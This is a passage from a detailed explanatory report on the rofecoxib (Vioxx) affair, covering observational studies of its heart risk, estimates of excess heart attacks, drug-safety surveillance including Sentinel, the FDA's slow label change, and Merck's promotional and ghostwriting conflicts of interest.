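| Rofecoxib, up to 25 mg | 58 | 188 | 1.23 | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| Rofecoxib, over 25 mg | 10 | 8 | 5.03 | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) |

Adjustment lowered the estimate for high-dose rofecoxib from 5 to 3 but raised the odds ratio for rofecoxib against celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, from 1.32 to 1.59.

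The score could correct only for what was in Kaiser's computer records, which had little information on smoking, family history or nonprescription aspirin. The researchers therefore telephoned a random sample of controls, and 817 of 1,015 took part. Among rofecoxib users, 23 percent took aspirin and 7 percent smoked, compared with 19 and 9 percent of celecoxib users. These differences were too small to account for the excess risk on rofecoxib, although the survey did not include anyone who had had a heart attack.

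A simpler weakness of the high-dose estimate is that it rests on only 18 people. Some patients with 25 mg tablets took two a day and others halved their 50 mg tablets, so a panel that did not know which patients were cases worked out the real doses from prescription histories. If the panel had put two of the ten high-dose cases in the lower-dose group, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been about 4 instead of 5.

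### What the record studies found

Ray's study appeared in October 2002, nearly two years before the withdrawal. Daniel Solomon and his colleagues followed with *Relationship between selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors and acute myocardial infarction in older adults* (2004), a case-control study of 54,475 people aged 65 or over. According to *COX-2 Inhibitor Controversy* (2004), the study's records covered 1998 to 2000 and came from state-sponsored drug benefits for older people and disabled people on low incomes. Graham presented his main results in August 2004, about five weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

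| Records | Rofecoxib compared with | Over 25 mg a day (95% interval) | Up to 25 mg a day (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Medicaid (2002) | No NSAID | 1.93 (1.09 to 3.42) in new users | No clear increase |
| State drug benefits (2004) | Celecoxib | 1.70 (1.07 to 2.71) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.44) |
| Kaiser Permanente (2005) | Celecoxib | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) |

All three groups found more heart disease at high doses, and each group's estimate was larger for high doses than for standard doses. This pattern is harder to explain by confounding than a single raised estimate, though doctors may have given higher doses to patients with more severe disease. The evidence for standard doses was weaker, because an excess of 20 to 50 percent is small enough that an unrecorded difference between patients could produce it.

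Other studies found no excess risk. In Ontario, 12,156 people aged 66 or over who started rofecoxib were no more likely to have a heart attack in the short term than people on other NSAIDs, but the researchers did not analyse high doses separately. In New Zealand's monitoring programme, celecoxib and rofecoxib users had similar rates of clotting events, but the confidence interval ran from about half the risk to 1.7 times the risk, too wide to exclude the differences that Solomon and Graham found.

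The records were also relevant to Merck's explanation for VIGOR, that naproxen protects the heart. If it did so as well as aspirin does, its users at Kaiser should have had an odds ratio well below 1, but theirs was 1.14. Published record studies were split, with some finding protection and others none. Many patients take naproxen only when they are in pain, and an occasional tablet does not affect platelets continuously, as aspirin does. The Kaiser result is therefore weaker evidence against Merck's explanation than it seems.

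Researchers and Merck also disagreed about how soon the danger began. Solomon and colleagues found rofecoxib's excess risk over celecoxib only in the first 90 days of use, contrary to Merck's claim that the risk appeared after 18 months. Graham's cases on rofecoxib had taken it for an average of about 113 days. His team read this as a sign of early risk, but the average would also be short if most people took the drug for only a few months.

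### The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases

Graham and his co-authors also estimated how many Americans rofecoxib had harmed. The principle is simple:

extra cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, 17.6 percent of them for high doses. The team took a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years from earlier studies of people on NSAIDs. They took the relative risks from Merck's trials instead of their own results, using 5 for high doses (from VIGOR) and 2 for standard doses (from APPROVe).

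Their published range implies about 7.3 million patient-years, or roughly 25 days of treatment per prescription. About 1.3 million of those patient-years were at high doses and 6.0 million at standard doses. With the lower background rate, the sum is

High doses: 1.285 million × 0.0079 × 4 = 40,600

Standard doses: 6.015 million × 0.0079 × 1 = 47,500

The total is 88,000 extra cases, or 138,000 with the higher background rate, which is close to the published upper figure of 140,000. High doses made up less than a fifth of use but account for almost half of the extra cases, because the calculation uses an added risk four times that of lower doses.

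The next table keeps the patient-years and the two background rates but changes the relative risks.

| Source of the relative risks | High dose | Standard dose | Extra US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR and APPROVe | 5 | 2 | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| The same, if naproxen protected as well as aspirin | 3.3 | 2 | 71,000 to 111,000 |
| Kaiser, against celecoxib | 3.58 | 1.47 | 49,000 to 76,000 |
| Kaiser, against past NSAID use | 3.00 | 1.23 | 31,000 to 49,000 |
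| Tennessee, against no NSAID | 1.93 | 1 | 9,000 to 15,000 |
| State drug benefits, against no NSAID | 1.14 | 1.14 | 8,000 to 13,000 |

If each prescription lasted 30 days, the top row would become 106,000 to 166,000. If rofecoxib users had been as healthy as the patients in the pooled trials, with 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, the top row would fall to 16,000, but that assumption is unrealistic because so many older people took the drug.

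In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the Senate that his own study implied nearly 28,000 extra cases, which he called extremely conservative. According to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), the figure came from an FDA memo covering 1999 to 2003 and 92.8 million prescriptions. Graham thought the larger range from the trials was more realistic, and stressed that it did not depend on the Kaiser data. However, BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says* presented that range as an application of the Kaiser findings to the whole country.

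Graham had good reason to prefer relative risks from randomised trials, which are more trustworthy. But VIGOR's figure of 5 came from a comparison with naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis, and its confidence interval was very wide. The estimate for standard doses is more reliable because APPROVe compared rofecoxib with placebo, although it too recorded few heart attacks (30). Applying either figure to people who took the drug for a few weeks assumes that the risk was fully present from the start. Many patients would otherwise have taken diclofenac or another NSAID with its own risks, so an earlier withdrawal would have prevented fewer heart attacks than rofecoxib caused.

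There is good evidence for tens of thousands of extra cases, and 140,000 is possible but near the top of the range the evidence supports. The number of deaths is even less certain. Of the Kaiser cases, 27 percent were fatal, while Graham's team cited a national proportion of 44 percent. Applying those proportions to 88,000 to 140,000 cases gives between 24,000 and 62,000 deaths, but too few people died in VIGOR or APPROVe to show that rofecoxib raised mortality.

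*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. It multiplies APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who ever took the drug. Counting patients instead of patient-years greatly inflates the result, because APPROVe's excess built up over an average of more than two years of treatment, whereas most of the 80 million probably took rofecoxib for much less time.

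### Could the records have raised the alarm sooner?

Four groups have used old records to see when a monitoring system would have detected the problem. The table compares the timing of the first alarms that three of them found with the progress of VIGOR, whose results Merck had in March 2000.

| Records and method | First alarm | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions to two Boston hospitals | January 2000 | VIGOR was still running |
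| Seven European databases | Third quarter of 2000 | Merck had sent VIGOR's results to the FDA |
| UK general practice, case-crossover | Within two years of launch (May 2001) | The FDA's advisers had reviewed VIGOR |
| UK general practice, nested case-control | Within three years of launch (May 2002) | The FDA had added VIGOR to the label |

Patadia and colleagues, whose search of VigiBase found no signal until the withdrawal, also looked for a link between rofecoxib and heart attacks in the records of about 30 million people in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They found a relative risk of 4.5 (95% interval 2.84 to 6.72) for the third quarter of 2000, which fell to about 2 over the next few years. Their method did not correct for confounding, and the early figures seem too high. By the end of 2000 the databases held 49 heart attacks in about 5,600 patient-years on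 rofecoxib, or about 9 per 1,000 patient-years. That is within the range that Graham's team used as the ordinary rate for Americans on NSAIDs. Rates differ between countries, so the comparison is rough, but much of the fourfold excess may arise because arthritis patients have more heart attacks than the general population. Researchers at the time would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

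Moslemzadeh and colleagues handled confounding better. They used British general practice records and included only people who had taken rofecoxib at some point, so every patient had needed a painkiller. They compared 3,218 people who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure with 10,745 controls, and also ran a case-crossover analysis of the same cases.

| Data up to | Nested case-control (95% interval) | Case-crossover (95% interval) |
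|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1.48 (0.95 to 2.32) | 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25) |
| Year 3 | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) | Not compared here |
| Withdrawal | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29) | 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18) |

In the nested case-control analysis, the estimate hardly changed between the second and third years, but the extra year narrowed the interval enough to exclude 1. The case-crossover analysis gave an earlier alarm because its estimate was much larger. Rising use of a new drug inflates case-crossover estimates, as the researchers acknowledge. They see the earlier alarm as an advantage of the design, but if bias caused it, a harmless drug would produce an alarm just as early.

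The fourth group, in Denmark, had already used a design that estimates the prescribing trend in people without heart attacks and removes it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that this design detected the link after about a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for a cohort study. This result supports comparing patients with themselves more strongly than the British result does.

The British records also differ from the American ones in important details. In the British records, the risk was about the same at low and high doses, 1.19 and 1.17, and rose only after three months of continuous use, by which time the excess risk in Solomon's study had disappeared. The British cases included heart failure, which general practice records capture less reliably than heart attacks, and the researchers had to guess the dose for patients who took tablets as needed. Either problem could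 have obscured a real pattern.

The earliest alarm is also the least convincing, because the researchers did not know which patients took rofecoxib. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) tracks monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and adds up their deviations from the average for 1997 and 1998, a method factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The researchers set the alarm to go off by chance about once in 50 months. It went off in January 2000, when admissions were 9 percent above the expected rate, and again from November 2000. The rate stayed high until October 2004, the month after the drug was withdrawn.

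Admissions for heart attacks were 18.5 percent higher while rofecoxib was on sale, a rise far too large for the drug to explain, though the timing matches closely. Graham's highest estimate, 140,000 cases over a little more than five years, comes to about 26,000 a year, or some 3 percent of the nearly one million Americans admitted to hospitals with heart attacks each year. In 1999, when use was still low, rofecoxib could have caused perhaps 6,000 cases, less than 1 percent. Celecoxib was more widely prescribed and could have added to the rise, but hardly enough to account for the rest.

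Doctors probably also began to diagnose milder heart attacks after September 2000, when European and American cardiologists adopted a more sensitive definition based on a blood test for the protein troponin. Brownstein and colleagues found that admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and aneurysms had not followed the same pattern as those for heart attacks. This makes a general change in hospital use unlikely but does not rule out a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks. The January 2000 alarm may also have been due to chance. With one false alarm expected every 50 months, the probability of at least one in the 13 months from January 1999 is about 23 percent.

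All four groups knew which drug and which disease to examine, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have been screening many drugs against many diseases. Screening 1,000 drugs against 20 diseases means testing 20,000 pairs, and even if no drug were harmful, about 500 pairs would show a significant excess of disease by chance at the usual threshold. Rofecoxib and heart attacks would have been one of hundreds of flagged pairs, although the prostacyclin theory gave a reason to look at it first.

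VIGOR did more than any database to point to the problem. Health records could have added a quick check on ordinary patients at ordinary doses, but that check was delayed, largely for practical reasons. Graham began his study after VIGOR appeared in November 2000, the data he used ended in December 2001, and the work took nearly three years. The Kaiser plan also had only 26,748 rofecoxib users. By the standard formula, detecting a 30 percent increase over a background rate of 7.9 per 1,000 takes about 25,000 patient-years on the drug and as many on a comparator. Americans took rofecoxib for about 330,000 patient-years in 1999. A network with a tenth of the country's prescriptions would have had enough data by the end of that year if its records had been ready to use.

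### Sentinel and the bleeding reports on dabigatran

In 2007, after the withdrawal, Congress required the FDA to set up a system to actively search health records for drug risks, and the agency began building Sentinel the following year. By 2016 the network covered 178 million health plan members, according to Patadia and colleagues. Sentinel uses records of patients' care, unlike AEMS, which holds reports of suspected harm.

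In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own data but convert them to a common format. To check a suspected safety problem, the agency sends each of them the same computer program, and they return summary results without patients' names. Because the data are already in a common format, an analysis doesn't have to start with years of preparation. By law, the FDA can order a company to carry out a new safety study only if it finds that adverse event reports and Sentinel would not answer the question.

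The large size of these databases reduces the role of chance but does not reduce confounding. Claims show whether a patient collected a prescription but not whether they took the drug. They usually lack information on smoking and on medicines bought without a prescription. Patients also leave the data when they change insurers, which makes it hard to study harms that take years to develop.

The blood thinner dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, was an early test. The FDA approved it in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of these patients had previously taken warfarin, which requires regular blood tests. Both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding, but the FDA soon received far more reports of serious and fatal bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to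 report another case, while bleeding on a new drug attracted attention.

FDA scientists used Sentinel's pilot network to compare bleeding rates in new users of the two drugs up to the end of 2011.

| Bleeding that led to hospital care | Dabigatran: events | Dabigatran: rate per 1,000 patient-years | Warfarin: events | Warfarin: rate per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or bowel | 16 | 5.8 | 160 | 12.8 |
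| Inside the skull | 8 | 2.9 | 109 | 8.8 |

By these figures, patients on dabigatran bled less than half as often as those on warfarin. The FDA announced in November 2012 that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran, and it did not restrict the drug.

That was enough to explain the surge of reports, but it did not show that dabigatran was safer, because the scientists had not adjusted for differences between the patients. Doctors may well have given the new drug to younger people with healthier kidneys. The table's lower rate of stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran was also a warning sign, because the large randomised trial behind the drug's approval had found more of this bleeding at the higher dose than on warfarin.

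A later FDA study led by Graham compared more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over, matched on their recorded illnesses and treatments. The relative risk on dabigatran was 0.34 for bleeding inside the skull and 1.28 for major stomach or bowel bleeding, in line with the trial. Patients on dabigatran also had fewer strokes and deaths. The FDA announced these results in 2014 and did not change the label.

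## What the record shows about the delay over Vioxx

Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000 and stopped selling rofecoxib a little over four years later. The agency and the company took the first 22 months to settle how the label should describe the heart attacks. For the remaining 29 months, they left the label's heart findings unchanged and waited for results from trials that Merck was running for other purposes.

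Much of the public evidence on these decisions is testimony, especially the hearing transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). At the hearing, held seven weeks after the withdrawal, Graham defended his own study, Kweder defended the office that had approved the drug, and Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended a company that patients were already suing. Because most of the main witnesses had something to defend, the most reliable points are those on which opposing witnesses agreed.

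### Twenty-two months to change a label

By June 2000 the FDA knew that VIGOR patients on rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Psaty told the senators that the outside board monitoring the trial had seen heart results by December 1999. He thought that if the trial had started early enough for the FDA to see those results before May 1999, the agency might not have approved the drug without more studies.

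The FDA reviewed the trial for eight months before presenting it to its Arthritis Advisory Committee on 8 February 2001, with two heart specialists added to the panel. According to Kweder, the committee recommended that the agency check whether Merck's other trials could measure heart risk properly. The FDA did so and also looked for existing data on lower doses.

Two sets of results reassured the FDA. In the Alzheimer's trials, patients on rofecoxib did not have more heart problems than those on placebo. Merck then supplied ADVANTAGE, a three-month trial of rofecoxib against naproxen in osteoarthritis, which allowed low-dose aspirin. Kweder said it had so few heart events that it gave no support for applying the VIGOR result to lower doses. ADVANTAGE was too small to show a risk by itself, but it strengthened the evidence for one when combined with other trials. When Jüni and colleagues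 added its six heart attacks to their pooled analysis, the P value fell from 0.025 to 0.010, so most of the six must have been in patients on rofecoxib.

In October 2001, according to documents that emerged in later lawsuits, the FDA sent Merck a draft label with the heart findings in the Warnings section. Merck objected and proposed the less prominent Precautions section. The FDA approved the final label on 11 April 2002, with the findings under Precautions.

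Kweder and the critics agreed that this had taken too long by normal standards. She told the senators that a label change usually takes several months at most. She attributed the delay to Merck still collecting data that might clarify the risk, and she called the company cooperative. Gilmartin likewise said that the FDA kept asking for more analysis of a confusing result. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher who had worked as a consultant to Merck, blamed the process. He said that the FDA had to negotiate the wording and that a company that disagreed could stall.

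Singh was right about the law. In 2001 the FDA could propose label wording and reject a company's proposals, but it could not order a new warning. Congress gave it that power in 2007. If a company refused a change, the agency could go to court or begin proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval, in which the company had a right to a hearing. Either would have been slow and out of proportion to a dispute over which section of a label should describe a trial.

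The FDA had some bargaining power, however. Merck wanted VIGOR's stomach results on the label and approval for rheumatoid arthritis, and it received both on the same day the heart findings were added to the label. The agency could have refused to discuss either until Merck accepted a warning. Merck also did not need to wait for the FDA, because the rules allowed a company to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards.

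### Where the heart findings went

*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004) lists the parts of the label that changed in April 2002: Clinical Studies, Precautions, Drug Interactions, and Dosage and Administration. The list does not include Warnings. The new label gave VIGOR's heart results alongside interim results from an Alzheimer's trial that showed no excess over placebo after 14 months.

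Singh read the senators a sentence stating that rofecoxib was "not a substitute for aspirin for cardiovascular prophylaxis", meaning the prevention of heart attacks. He asked whether any doctor in the world had ever prescribed it for that. The advice had some use, because patients might otherwise have stopped taking aspirin, assuming that any painkiller of this kind protects the heart. But it also supported Merck's explanation of VIGOR, that the danger came from a lack of protection and not from the drug.

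Singh also objected that Merck had insisted on including the Alzheimer's results, while the label omitted two trials, 085 and 090, with less favourable results. Graham said that trial 090 had found nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack on a low dose. That trial was small, so the figure is very imprecise, but the label could have mentioned it as a reason for doubt. The label also did not indicate that almost twice as many patients had died on rofecoxib as on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials.

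Senator Grassley asked why the findings had not gone under Warnings, where Singh said the FDA's own heart reviewer, Shari Targum, had recommended putting them. Kweder replied that Targum had wanted further studies and the information in the label, and that the FDA had done both. She did not say which section Targum had preferred. She added that the difference between the two sections was of little practical help to doctors and that the agency was about to merge them.

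Psaty compared rofecoxib with hormone treatment for menopause. The FDA gave those hormones a boxed warning after a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that they raised the risk of heart disease and stroke. He saw no public health reason for treating the two differently. The one scientific reason was that the hormone trial had a placebo group and VIGOR did not. That justifies a milder warning for rofecoxib, but hardly justifies having none in the Warnings section.

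### Waiting for other trials

After April 2002 the FDA did not ask Merck to change the heart-related limits again. It concentrated on trials under way in Alzheimer's disease, prostate cancer and bowel polyps. According to Kweder, every trial of long-term use had a safety monitoring committee and a panel of experts who judged possible heart events without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and the FDA required Merck to submit the heart data as they became available.

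Meanwhile, the studies of health records were appearing, with mixed results at ordinary doses and more consistent ones at high doses. The senators also had documents about a study of insurance records that Merck had commissioned from a research firm, Ingenix, and that few people outside Merck had seen. Grassley said Ingenix had found a 35 percent higher risk of heart attack or angina on rofecoxib, and that Merck had known this since November 2003. Gilmartin replied that he did not know the results and that Merck published all such studies, favourable or not. The researchers had only recently submitted this one to a journal. Like the other record studies, it could not have settled the question, but Graham said its findings were virtually identical to his, and doctors could have used them ten months before the withdrawal.

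Graham's experience suggests that the FDA's drug reviewers regarded the matter as closed. In August 2004 he concluded in a conference poster that nobody should take high-dose rofecoxib. He said that managers pressed him to soften this conclusion, and that the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing it because the agency was not planning such a warning. According to Kweder, colleagues questioned the conclusion because the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days, and Graham revised it voluntarily. The same month, the FDA approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis. Graham said that on 22 September the director responsible for the drug asked why he had studied its heart risk at all, since the label had already changed.

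### Why nobody ran a heart trial

Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol called for a trial of Vioxx's heart risk in August 2001. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, blamed Merck for not running one and the FDA for not requiring one. They wanted any company whose drug showed signs of harm after approval to start new trials at once and to justify keeping the drug on sale.

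Under the law at the time, the FDA could ask for a dedicated trial of heart risk but generally could not require one for a drug that already had full approval. It does not seem to have pressed for one either. When Senator John Breaux asked whether the agency had ever required a test of heart risk, Kweder answered that the existing trials would be informative, since a heart attack or stroke is hard to miss, and that there were not many other ways to design a trial. Gilmartin said that Merck had consulted outside advisers and agreed with the FDA to combine the heart results of three large placebo trials, two of which had already begun. Singh said that, in his opinion, the company had avoided a dedicated trial for commercial reasons.

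Testing the drug's heart risk posed real difficulties. A long trial in arthritis patients could not easily use placebo, for the same reason that VIGOR had not, and doctors might hesitate to give people with heart disease a drug suspected of causing clots. Yet many such people were already taking it. Psaty cited a study in which 42 percent of rofecoxib users had a history of major heart or circulatory disease.

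Enrolling them would also have made the trial much smaller. Suppose that people with heart disease have 4 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years. By the standard formula used earlier, an investigator needs about 65 events to detect a doubling of risk and about 456 to detect a 30 percent increase:

Doubling: 65 / 0.06 ≈ 1,100 patient-years

A 30 percent increase: 456 / 0.046 ≈ 9,900 patient-years

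A trial of 1,000 people for little more than a year could have tested for a risk as large as the one APPROVe found. Showing that rofecoxib was as safe as another painkiller would have taken far longer. The PRECISION trial, which showed this for celecoxib, took about ten years.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in people trying to avoid bowel polyps, because it could give half of them placebo for three years. Kweder told the senators that the discovery "resulted from FDA's vigilance" in requiring long-term trials, but that overstates the agency's role. By the FDA's own account, APPROVe began enrolling patients in 2000, before the advisers had met. The agency can take credit for close monitoring of heart events, but Merck had started the trial to find a new use for the drug.

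### One week in September 2004

Merck heard from APPROVe's safety board on the evening of 23 September 2004 and received the data the next morning. It contacted the FDA on 27 September, met officials on the 28th and announced the withdrawal on the 30th.

The FDA said that Merck had decided to withdraw Vioxx "independent of input from FDA", and that the agency had not yet been able to examine the data as closely as Merck had. It agreed that there were significant safety concerns, but it had not asked for a recall. Gilmartin told the senators that Merck could probably have kept selling the drug with a revised label, but chose not to because patients had alternatives. But Claire Bombardier, VIGOR's lead author, who was among the advisers Merck consulted that month, said many of them wanted the drug to stay on sale so that patients would have more choice.

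Merck took 22 months to agree with the FDA on a few paragraphs of the Vioxx label, but only a week to stop selling the drug, which earned $2.5 billion a year. The evidence was clearer in 2004, and Merck could withdraw the drug without negotiating with the FDA. Had the company chosen to revise the label instead, the FDA would have had to negotiate again, as it did in 2001, with better evidence but no additional power.

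### The decision on the other COX-2 inhibitors

That left two other COX-2 inhibitors on the American market, celecoxib and valdecoxib (Bextra), both sold by Pfizer. According to Karha and Topol, Pfizer had already announced in October 2004 that patients who took valdecoxib after heart bypass surgery had more heart attacks and strokes.

In February 2005 the FDA held a three-day public meeting at which 32 outside advisers reviewed the painkillers Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra. Some of the advisers had financial ties to the drugs' makers. The panel agreed unanimously that all three drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, then voted on whether each drug's benefits justified its sale.

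| Drug | For sale | Against | Abstained | Outcome in April 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 31 | 1 | 0 | Stayed on sale with a boxed warning |
| Valdecoxib | 17 | 13 | 2 | Withdrawn at the FDA's request |
| Rofecoxib | 17 | 15 | 0 | Stayed off the market |

The advisers would narrowly have allowed rofecoxib back on the market, but Merck never resumed sales. The FDA did not follow their close vote on valdecoxib, and Pfizer withdrew that drug at the agency's request on 7 April 2005, according to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*. The agency was concerned about heart risk, but valdecoxib also caused rare but sometimes fatal skin reactions, and the FDA saw no advantage over other painkillers that justified the additional danger.

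The FDA also asked for a boxed warning about heart and stomach risks on all other prescription NSAIDs, including naproxen. It concluded that the trials did not allow it to rank the drugs by heart risk, and that the older drugs, which few long trials had compared with placebo, should not appear safer merely for lack of data. In 2002, the FDA had kept a fivefold difference in a large trial out of the Warnings section because it might not reflect harm from rofecoxib. It was now requiring its strongest warning for drugs with much less evidence against them, based on placebo trials of rofecoxib and celecoxib. Doctors got a consistent message, but it left out differences between the drugs that later pooled analyses suggested were real.

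### Which explanation fits which delay

Gilmartin's defence was that trials before APPROVe had shown no excess cardiovascular risk over placebo. This is a reasonable explanation of why neither Merck nor the FDA withdrew the drug in 2001 or 2002.

Conflicting evidence doesn't explain the 22-month delay, because a label can describe conflicting evidence, as the 2002 label did. The advisers already had both VIGOR and the conflicting Alzheimer's data in February 2001, and the following 14 months added little that changed the text. The FDA didn't need proof either, since reasonable evidence was already enough for a warning. A fivefold difference in heart attacks, with a known mechanism that could produce it, met that standard. Negotiation explains most of the 14 months, and the FDA's slow review explains much of the eight before them.

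Two official inquiries in 2006 examined why the FDA was slow in such cases. One, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had no clear and effective process for deciding what to do about safety problems after approval. The staff who monitored drugs on the market could only advise the office that had approved them, and the agency generally could not require new studies. The GAO examined four drugs in detail, including valdecoxib and cerivastatin but not rofecoxib (Vioxx), so its findings are consistent with the Vioxx case but are not evidence about it.

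After the withdrawal, the FDA commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, which also found that the agency's legal powers were unclear, that it had too little money for safety work after approval, and that there was friction between the two offices. The Institute recommended giving the safety staff joint authority over decisions on marketed drugs, but did not recommend the independent safety centre that Psaty had proposed to the senators.

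The FDA's weak powers explain part of the delay in changing the label. Its divided organisation explains more of the 29 months after the label change, when no office was obliged to reconsider the drug as each new study appeared. Reviewers who believed the label had dealt with the problem had no reason to reopen it. Graham wanted to reopen it but had no authority to do so.

Topol's criticism also applies mainly to those 29 months. A small trial in heart patients, begun soon after the February 2001 meeting, could plausibly have reported in 2003, a year or so before APPROVe. About two million Americans were taking rofecoxib when sales ended. With the background rate and the doubled risk that Graham's team used for standard doses, a year of use on that scale means about 16,000 extra heart attacks:

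2,000,000 × 0.0079 × (2 − 1) ≈ 16,000

Kaiser's relative risk of 1.47 against celecoxib gives a figure of about 7,400. An earlier withdrawal would have prevented fewer than either figure, since the substitutes also carried risks.

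## Conflicts of interest in the Vioxx case

A conflict of interest arises when someone who judges a drug's safety also stands to gain or lose from the judgment. It does not mean the person judged dishonestly. Merck had the largest interest in rofecoxib (Vioxx), but some of the researchers, editors, regulators and advisers who dealt with the drug had interests too. Much of the evidence comes from internal Merck documents that patients' lawyers obtained, and several of the researchers who analysed them had worked for those lawyers.

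### Sales and promotion

Merck sold $2.5 billion of rofecoxib in 2003, and its shares fell by 27 percent on the day it withdrew the drug, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. A heart warning would have put some of those sales at risk, especially because celecoxib, the main rival, did not carry one.

Merck kept promoting Vioxx while it negotiated the drug's label with the FDA in 2001. That September the agency sent Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, an eight-page warning letter. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, printed extracts in which the FDA accused Merck of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR. The FDA accepted that naproxen might have protected patients, but objected that Merck did not tell doctors this was only a hypothesis.

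The FDA ordered Merck to stop its Vioxx campaign and write to doctors to correct it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Merck to End Vioxx Promotions* (2001). A Merck spokesperson replied that the company stood by the drug's "overall and cardiovascular safety", according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*.

In a 2001 bulletin, Merck also told its 3,000 sales representatives "DO NOT INITIATE DISCUSSIONS" about the FDA meeting that had reviewed the drug's safety. In other internal documents, the company described heart concerns as "obstacles" and named a campaign to overcome them "Project Offense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*.

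Merck had a legal argument for saying little about VIGOR, because a company may promote a drug only in line with its label, and the label did not describe the trial until April 2002. But according to the Department of Justice, Merck went beyond the label for nearly three years by promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use.

### ADVANTAGE, a trial with a marketing purpose

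Merck started the ADVANTAGE trial in 1999, as rofecoxib went on sale. It compared the drug with naproxen in more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis, at 600 sites. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) concluded from Merck's documents that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial, a study that a company presents as research but runs mainly to get doctors used to prescribing its product. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that Merck had hidden this from the patients, the doctors who recruited them and the ethics boards that approved the study.

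One of the documents, a form nominating marketing staff for an award, listed among the trial's objectives letting an important group of doctors try the product to "accelerate uptake of Vioxx". In a memo, an employee conceded that the trial might be a seeding study but added, "let's not call it that in our internal documents". Merck's head of research called the trial "intellectually redundant". According to NEJM Clinician, Merck also tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for Vioxx and for a competing drug.

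Jonathan Edelman of Merck answered these points in *Bad seed?* (2008), an article in a newsletter for ethics boards. He said that Merck's medical and scientific affairs department, not marketing, had designed the trial, and that committees in the research division had reviewed it. VIGOR was measuring ulcers and bleeding, while ADVANTAGE tested how well ordinary patients of family doctors tolerated the drug. According to Edelman, the award form merely praised staff for making commercial use of the research, the head of research was referring to the heart results, and the person who wrote the "seeding" memo had misunderstood the term.

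Hill's team had searched about a million documents for words such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", which was bound to produce more evidence of marketing than of science. But Edelman's explanation of the award form is hard to reconcile with its wording, which listed getting doctors to try the drug as an objective of the study. Both accounts may be partly right. Hill called the science sound and objected mainly that patients had accepted a risk without knowing why Merck was running the trial.

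The FDA took some reassurance from the small number of heart events in the ADVANTAGE trial. A Merck scientist initially attributed the death of one patient, a 73-year-old woman on rofecoxib, to a heart attack. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* describes e-mails in which a Merck vice-president urged a colleague to revise his opinion of the cause "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck then gave the cause as unknown in reports to the FDA and in the published article. Because the trial had so few heart events, even one more could have changed how its results looked.

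### Articles that Merck drafted

Joseph Ross and three colleagues, including Hill, used the same court documents to study who wrote the medical literature on rofecoxib. In 16 of 20 early trial reports, the lead author was an academic, but Merck's documents named a Merck employee as the author of the first draft. For review articles, Merck hired medical writing companies and offered academics between $750 and $2,500 to sign them, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

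Ross's team also examined 72 published reviews that Merck staff had discussed before publication. Half disclosed neither Merck's sponsorship nor a payment to the author. Merck did not necessarily write all 72. A writer for the magazine The Rheumatologist searched the documents and confirmed some cases of ghostwriting, but for one review on the list, the only document that mentioned its author was an unrelated grant request to a different company.

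Merck's lawyer, Jim Fitzpatrick, said that the academics had helped to draft and review the papers they signed, and that in 2003 the company had adopted guidelines to make its payments clearer. An academic who revises a company's draft may fully agree with it, but readers could not tell that Merck had decided what a paper would argue before choosing its author.

### Two counts of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

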